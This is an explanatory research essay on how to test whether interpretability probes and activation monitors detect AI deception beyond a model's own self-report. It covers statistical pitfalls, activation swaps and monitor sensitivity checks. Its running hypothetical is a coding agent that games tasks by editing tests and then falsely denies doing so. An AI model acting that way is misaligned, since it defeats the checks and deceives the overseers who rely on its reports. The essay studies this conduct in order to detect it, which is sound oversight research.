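A tool can agree with a model's self-report without adding any information. To test whether it adds any, researchers have to measure the gain beyond the self-report and then work out where that gain comes from.

### An audit of 1,000 episodes

Suppose a developer gives a coding agent 1,000 tasks, and it cheats on 200 of them by editing the tests that its code has to pass. The developer knows which ones from the file records. After each task, the developer asks the agent whether it cheated. It admits to 150 of the 200 cases and never confesses falsely. Of its 850 denials, 50 are false. The table shows how many tasks of each kind two tools flag as cheating.

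| | 150 admissions | 50 false denials | 800 true denials | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 150 | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| Tool B | 80 | 30 | 20 | 89% |

Tool A is more accurate, but it flags exactly the episodes that the agent admits to, so the developer could get the same 95% accuracy by always believing the agent.

Tool B misses 70 of the admitted cases, which doesn't matter to a developer who already has the admissions. It flags 50 of the 850 denials, and 30 of those 50 (60%) are false. If the developer picked denials at random, only 5.9% would be false. A developer who counts an episode as cheating whenever the agent admits it or Tool B flags it catches 180 of the 200 cases instead of 150, but also falsely accuses the agent in 20 episodes. Measured by conditional mutual information, Tool B removes 0.09 of the 0.27 bits of uncertainty that the report leaves per episode on average, and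 Tool A removes none.

### Incremental validity

Psychologists would say that Tool B has incremental validity, meaning that it improves prediction beyond what other data already allow. Lee Sechrest proposed the concept in 1963, according to *The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment* (Hunsley and Meyer, 2003). He argued that a psychological test meant for practical use should predict better than the information assessors routinely collect. At a minimum, it should improve on a brief case history, simple biographical facts and a short interview. For a language model, the self-report is the closest equivalent to the short interview.

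Richer data do not always pass this test. Hunsley and Meyer cite a 1984 review in which adding videotapes of interviews to the transcripts did not make psychological assessments more valid. They also warn that a measure can improve a statistical prediction without improving people's judgment, because people combine information less consistently than an equation does. Language models can have the same problem. In one case, Claude judged backdoored code less accurately with a probe's scores than without them.

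The size of the gain also depends on how common the outcome is. Hunsley and Meyer repeat a textbook warning that even a valid test is likely to add very little when the outcome is very rare. Tool B flags 60% of false denials and 2.5% of true ones. If one denial in 1,000 were false, only about 2.3% of its flags would be right.

### A procedure in seven steps

The audit shows that Tool B adds information to the report, but not where that information comes from. A fuller test has seven steps, each ruling out a different mistake.

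| Step | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| 1. Name the target and label it from a source independent of the report | A tool that scores well by reproducing the report's mistakes |
| 2. Fix what the observer already has | Credit for something the observer could look up |
| 3. Build the strongest text-only baseline | A tool that only reads the text better than a weak reader |
| 4. Compare predictions with and without the tool on held-out cases | Overfitting, and a high score that only duplicates the report |
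| 5. Look at cases where the report is wrong | A tool that succeeds only where the report does |
| 6. Remove or swap the activations | Answers that come from the question, the tool's own knowledge or the text |
| 7. Change the internal state but not the text | A tool that tracks something that merely accompanies the state |

### Choosing the target and the labels

A test can target an action, a belief or an intention, and each needs different evidence. File records can establish that an agent edited a test, but not that it meant to deceive anyone. Smith and colleagues compare this with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining gets it outside, without any idea of what its owner believes. To find out, the owner could be clearly sceptical and see whether the dog keeps whining. Similarly, a developer could tell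 the agent in some episodes that someone will check the files, and see whether its denials of the edit change.

Cooney and colleagues point out that labelling beliefs is partly circular, because establishing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore test a detector only on lies that someone can recognise in at least one setting, though the detector can be used in a different one. To check whether their models had absorbed a secret belief about the user's gender, Cooney and colleagues asked for translations into languages such as French, where the grammar can depend on the speaker's gender. On indirect questions like these, models built on Qwen 3.5 acted on the belief 60% of the time, and those built on Qwen 3.6 78% of the time. This evidence doesn't depend on whether the models admit the belief when asked.

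Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes something. The conversation may contain clear evidence for the belief, the model may state it once the pressure to say otherwise is gone, or the model may have needed to learn it to do well in training. Evidence in the conversation is the easiest to collect, but anyone who reads the transcript has it too. Labels based on it can be used to train a probe, but they can't establish that the probe finds information that isn't in the transcript.

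Labels can also favour one of the competing tools, a problem similar to incorporation bias in medicine. In Hunsley and Meyer's example, basing diagnoses on interviews with parents gives the parents' questionnaires an unfair advantage over those from teachers and adolescents. Cooney and colleagues' monitor had a similar advantage when it read the same visible reasoning that the researchers had used to verify the lies.

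### A fair text-only baseline

Before looking at any results, researchers should decide whether the observer has the self-report alone, the whole transcript, the probabilities of the model's possible replies, or the ability to rerun the model. Information from an interpretability tool may be new to an observer who has only the self-report but already available to one who has the whole transcript.

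The comparison should use the most informative form of the self-report. A model that answers "no" with 51% probability gives a different report from one that answers "no" with 99% probability, but recording only the answers hides this difference. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' test of hidden goals, the probabilities of admitting and denying worked about as well as the probe. A researcher who had recorded only the denials would have credited the probe with information already in those probabilities.

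Psychologists know this as the problem of a badly measured control. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate it with simulated data for 120 summer days. Swimming pool deaths correlate with ice cream sales at 0.49 because hot weather increases both. Controlling for the recorded temperature removes the relationship, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it feels only lowers the correlation to 0.33. The ratings measure temperature imperfectly, and ice cream sales reflect some of the variation in temperature that they miss. In 92% of 10,000 repetitions of the simulation, sales appeared to add information beyond the ratings.

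Collecting more data makes this worse. The table shows how often a standard significance test falsely indicates that a predictor adds something to a control. The rate should be 5%. Reliability, the share of a measurement's variation that reflects the real quantity, is the same for the predictor and the control. The control has the given correlation with both the predictor and the outcome.

| Cases | Correlation | Error rate at reliability 0.4 | Error rate at reliability 0.8 |
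|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.5 | 20% | 9% |
| 300 | 0.4 | 19% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 48% | 16% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 76% | 25% |

A larger sample makes it easier to detect whatever the control has missed, and the test attributes this remainder to the new predictor.

A weak text-only baseline has the same effect. Suppose Tool B detects only odd remarks in the agent's account of its work, and a careful reader of the transcripts would flag the same 50 denials. Tool B adds nothing for that reader. But suppose the developer instead uses a simple text classifier that detects only half of the remarks, and so flags 15 of the false denials and 10 of the true ones. Of the 825 denials left, 35 (4.2%) are false. Tool B flags 25 of the 825, and 15 of those are false, which is 60% again. Tool B looks as good as before, although everything it detects is in the text.

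Two imperfect measures of the same thing can also each appear to add information that the other lacks. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's calculations, both measures have a reliability of 0.8, and the quantity they measure correlates at 0.5 with the outcome. With 300 cases, researchers would wrongly conclude more than 65% of the time that the two measure different things. A probe and a self-report that both follow the tone of a conversation could mislead researchers in this way.

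Westfall and Yarkoni recommend models that account for measurement error. When researchers don't know how reliable a measure is, they can assume a range of reliabilities and see whether the conclusion changes. With a text-only baseline, they could compare the tool against increasingly capable readers. If the tool's gain over the baseline keeps shrinking as the reader improves, the tool is probably reading the text. If the gain levels off well above zero, this becomes less likely, although a still better reader might remove the gain.

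As Hunsley and Meyer explain, Sechrest recognised that a test may add something to an existing one only because it measures the same thing more reliably. This helps if the aim is only better prediction, but it is not evidence of new information.

### Comparing like with like

Researchers fit one predictor to the report and the baseline, and another to those two plus the tool's reading, then score both on held-out episodes. Hewitt and colleagues' conditional probing makes the same comparison. All versions of a task should go into the same set, either training or test, because a predictor might otherwise rely on details of a task it was trained on.

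Cases where the report is wrong can give misleading results. In the 50 false denials, the agent always cheated, so a tool that flags everything would be right every time. A tool trained only on cases where a yes-or-no report is wrong could also score perfectly by reversing the report. Ashuach and colleagues avoided a similar problem by not retraining their probes on the questions that only one of two models got right.

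In the audit, the useful comparison is between how often the tool flags the 50 false denials and how often it flags the 800 true ones. The agent gives the same answer in all of them, so any difference must come from something other than that answer.

### What significance tests assume

A tool adds nothing to the self-report if its reading is conditionally independent of the target, meaning that the two are unrelated among cases with the same report. This is easy to test when the report is a yes or a no. The developer can shuffle Tool B's 50 flags at random among the 850 denials many times and count how many land on false denials each time. The average would be about three, so the 30 false denials that Tool B flagged are far too many to be luck.

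Testing for information beyond the report is much harder when the report can take any value on a continuous scale. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that no test can then work without further assumptions. If a test wrongly finds a gain at most 5% of the time in every possible situation where there is none, it will also detect any real gain at most 5% of the time, which is no better than ignoring the data and announcing a gain at random 5% of the time.

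To see why, suppose a model rates its own confidence with unlimited decimal places, and its internal state determines the digits from the twentieth place onwards. The report then contains the state, so a tool that reads the state adds nothing. But the data would look almost the same if the later digits were meaningless, in which case the tool would add a lot. Researchers have to assume that the relationship between report and state is not so intricate. Shah and Peters note that this problem doesn't arise when the control has only a few possible values, because researchers can test within each value, as with the shuffled flags. This isn't practical with full transcripts, even though they are made of discrete words, because hardly any two are identical.

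Shah and Peters' own test uses the control to predict both the tool's reading and the target. It then multiplies the two prediction errors in each case and averages the products. If the average differs from zero by more than chance allows, the tool and the target are related in a way that the control doesn't explain. The test assumes that both predictions are accurate enough for the product of their mean squared errors to shrink faster than 1/n as the number of cases n grows. When the control is a transcript, a poor text reader will violate this assumption and can produce a false gain. The test can also miss a real gain if positive and negative relationships cancel out.

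Nested-model tests are more familiar. A researcher fits a regression with the report as a predictor, adds the tool's output, and checks whether the output's coefficient differs from zero. *Panning for Gold* (2016) proves that, for a common family of regressions, the coefficient is zero exactly when the tool adds no information beyond the report. This holds only if the regression has the right form and no predictor can be computed exactly from the others.

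A tool that copies the report breaks the second condition. Suppose the report is a number and the tool only indicates whether that number is above zero. The tool can't add any information, but if the probability of cheating jumps when the report crosses zero, a regression can use the tool to fit the jump and give it a nonzero coefficient. *Panning for Gold* gives an example with this structure, in which the redundant variable has a coefficient of 1. A model flexible enough to fit the jump from the report alone wouldn't need the tool.

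*Panning for Gold* also proposes the conditional randomization test. The researcher keeps the real reports and targets but replaces the tool's readings with simulated ones, drawn from the readings the tool tends to give for each report. If the real readings predict the target better than nearly all the simulated sets do, the tool adds information. The test makes as many assumptions as possible about the predictors and as few as possible about how the outcome depends on them, as *A Power Analysis of the Conditional Randomization Test and Knockoffs* (2020) describes. The researcher has to know how the tool's readings vary among cases with the same report, but doesn't need a correct model of how cheating depends on the reports and readings.

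When the self-report is a yes-or-no answer, researchers can test for further information by shuffling the probe's readings among cases with the same answer. This test fails when the control is the whole transcript, because a fixed model and a fixed probe are deterministic and give only one reading for each transcript. Every simulated reading would equal the real one, so the test could never find a gain. Researchers can control for a text reader's score instead, but the result then applies only to that reader.

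### Swapping the activations

Removing the activations shows how much a verbalizer can answer from the question and its own knowledge. Replacing them with another model's activations for the same text tests whether the verbalizer needs activations from the model being studied. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tests a narrower question, whether a monitor needs the activations from the original conversation or works as well with those produced when the same model rereads the conversation in a different form.

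Researchers gave four models stories in which people asked whether they had been in the wrong, along with a hint about the answer, then ran each question again without the hint. If a model gave the hinted answer only when the hint was present, they labelled the hint as having changed the answer. These labels didn't depend on anything the model said about itself. The monitor was a small set of extra weights that switched on only after the conversation ended, so it could read the earlier activations but not alter them.

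The researchers trained one monitor on the original conversations and others on three kinds of replay. One replay paraphrased the user's message, another put the original words into a single message, and a third kept the conversation intact but added a system prompt. Each monitor had to predict what happened in the original conversation. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Source of the prediction | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
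|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model, without training | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| How strongly the model favoured its answer | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Paraphrased replay | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Replay in a single message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Replay with a system prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Original conversation | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The monitor beat the model's self-report by 0.17 to 0.32, but the original activations added at most 0.014 over the best replay. Most of the monitor's success therefore didn't depend on anything unique to the original conversation. An outside reader might still have done worse, because the replays used the same model, which may have leaned towards the same answers when it reread the text.

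The average is small, but results vary between questions. Oldfield and colleagues looked separately at questions where paraphrasing changed whether the hint made a difference. Every method did worse on these, but the monitor trained on the original conversations still had the highest average AUROC for all four models, often by a larger margin than before. For one model, the simple measure of how strongly it favoured its answer scored 0.275 lower on these questions than on the rest. The meaning of the text is a poor guide on these questions, so they are a good place to look for information that the text doesn't supply.

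### Changing the internal state

The last step is to change the model's internal state while keeping the text the same, for example by concept injection, and see whether the tool's reading changes. A tool that reads only the text will give the same reading. Researchers should also do the reverse, changing the wording but not the internal state, to check that the reading does not change.

The change has to come from a source other than the tool. Suppose a linear probe with weights w gives the activations h a score of w · h. If a researcher steers the model by adding αw to those activations, the new score is

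w · (h + αw) = w · h + α‖w‖²

Adding αw to a model's activations raises the score of a linear probe with weights w by α‖w‖², whatever the probe measures. A probe for message length would pass this test as easily as a probe for deception. A better test is whether the probe can distinguish two models that give the same denial when someone else has created a state in only one of them, such as a goal planted by fine-tuning.

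### How to read the result

The size of a gain doesn't show what caused it. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* points out that researchers use the same statistical test to control for a confounder, look for a direct effect and measure incremental validity. Reversing one causal arrow can turn a confounder into a mediator without changing any of the correlations. Researchers have to intervene and measure again to tell the explanations apart.

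| Result | Possible explanation | Further test | Outcome that supports the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gain | The tool copies the report | Replace the report with its opposite | The reading follows the new report |
| No gain | The report is honest and leaves little to add | Use episodes with false reports | A gain appears |
| No gain | The tool reads activations badly | Plant a known signal in the activations | The tool misses it |
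| Gain | The tool reads the text better than the baseline does | Add a stronger reader of the transcript | The gain shrinks towards zero |
| Gain | The report is a collider | Compare the tool with the target, ignoring the report | The two are unrelated |
| Gain | The tool reads the state | Change the state but not the text | The reading changes with the state |

If the agent had admitted all 200 cases of cheating, no tool could have added anything to its reports. A tool that read its internal state perfectly would have flagged the same 200 episodes as a tool that searched for the word "yes". To tell the two apart, the developer could replace each admission with a denial and run both tools again. The word search would no longer flag any episodes, but the tool that reads internal state should still flag them, which would make it valuable if the agent ever stopped being honest. A false denial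 written into the conversation might itself affect the agent's state, so it is safer to take the reading before anyone asks the question, if the tool allows it.

A tool may also show no gain because it is insensitive, so Oldfield and colleagues tested their monitors' sensitivity before their main experiment. They added a fixed random vector to a model's activations in some conversations and subtracted it in others, choosing at random. The text contained no clue about which they had done, but their monitors could distinguish the two cases. Passing this check doesn't guarantee that the monitors would detect a subtler, natural state, but if they had failed it, a null result would have been meaningless.

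A gain from a collider is easy to overlook. Suppose the developer asks about half of the 1,000 episodes directly and about the other half vaguely. The agent cheats 100 times in each half, and admits all 100 cases when asked directly but only 50 when asked vaguely. A tool that detects only vague questions flags 500 episodes, and the agent cheated in 20% of them, the same rate as in the whole audit. Yet 11% of the denials it flags are false, while none of the other denials are. The tool contains no information about the agent's state, and asking the same question every time would remove the gain.

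Tool B's gain can't come entirely from a collider, because even when we ignore the reports, it flags 55% of the episodes with cheating and 2.5% of those without. Its information may still come from the text, so the developer should next give the transcripts to the most capable reader available. Even if Tool B adds something beyond that reader's findings, a better reader might later find the same information in the transcripts. Intervening on the agent's state while keeping the text the same avoids this problem, because no reader could tell the two conditions apart.
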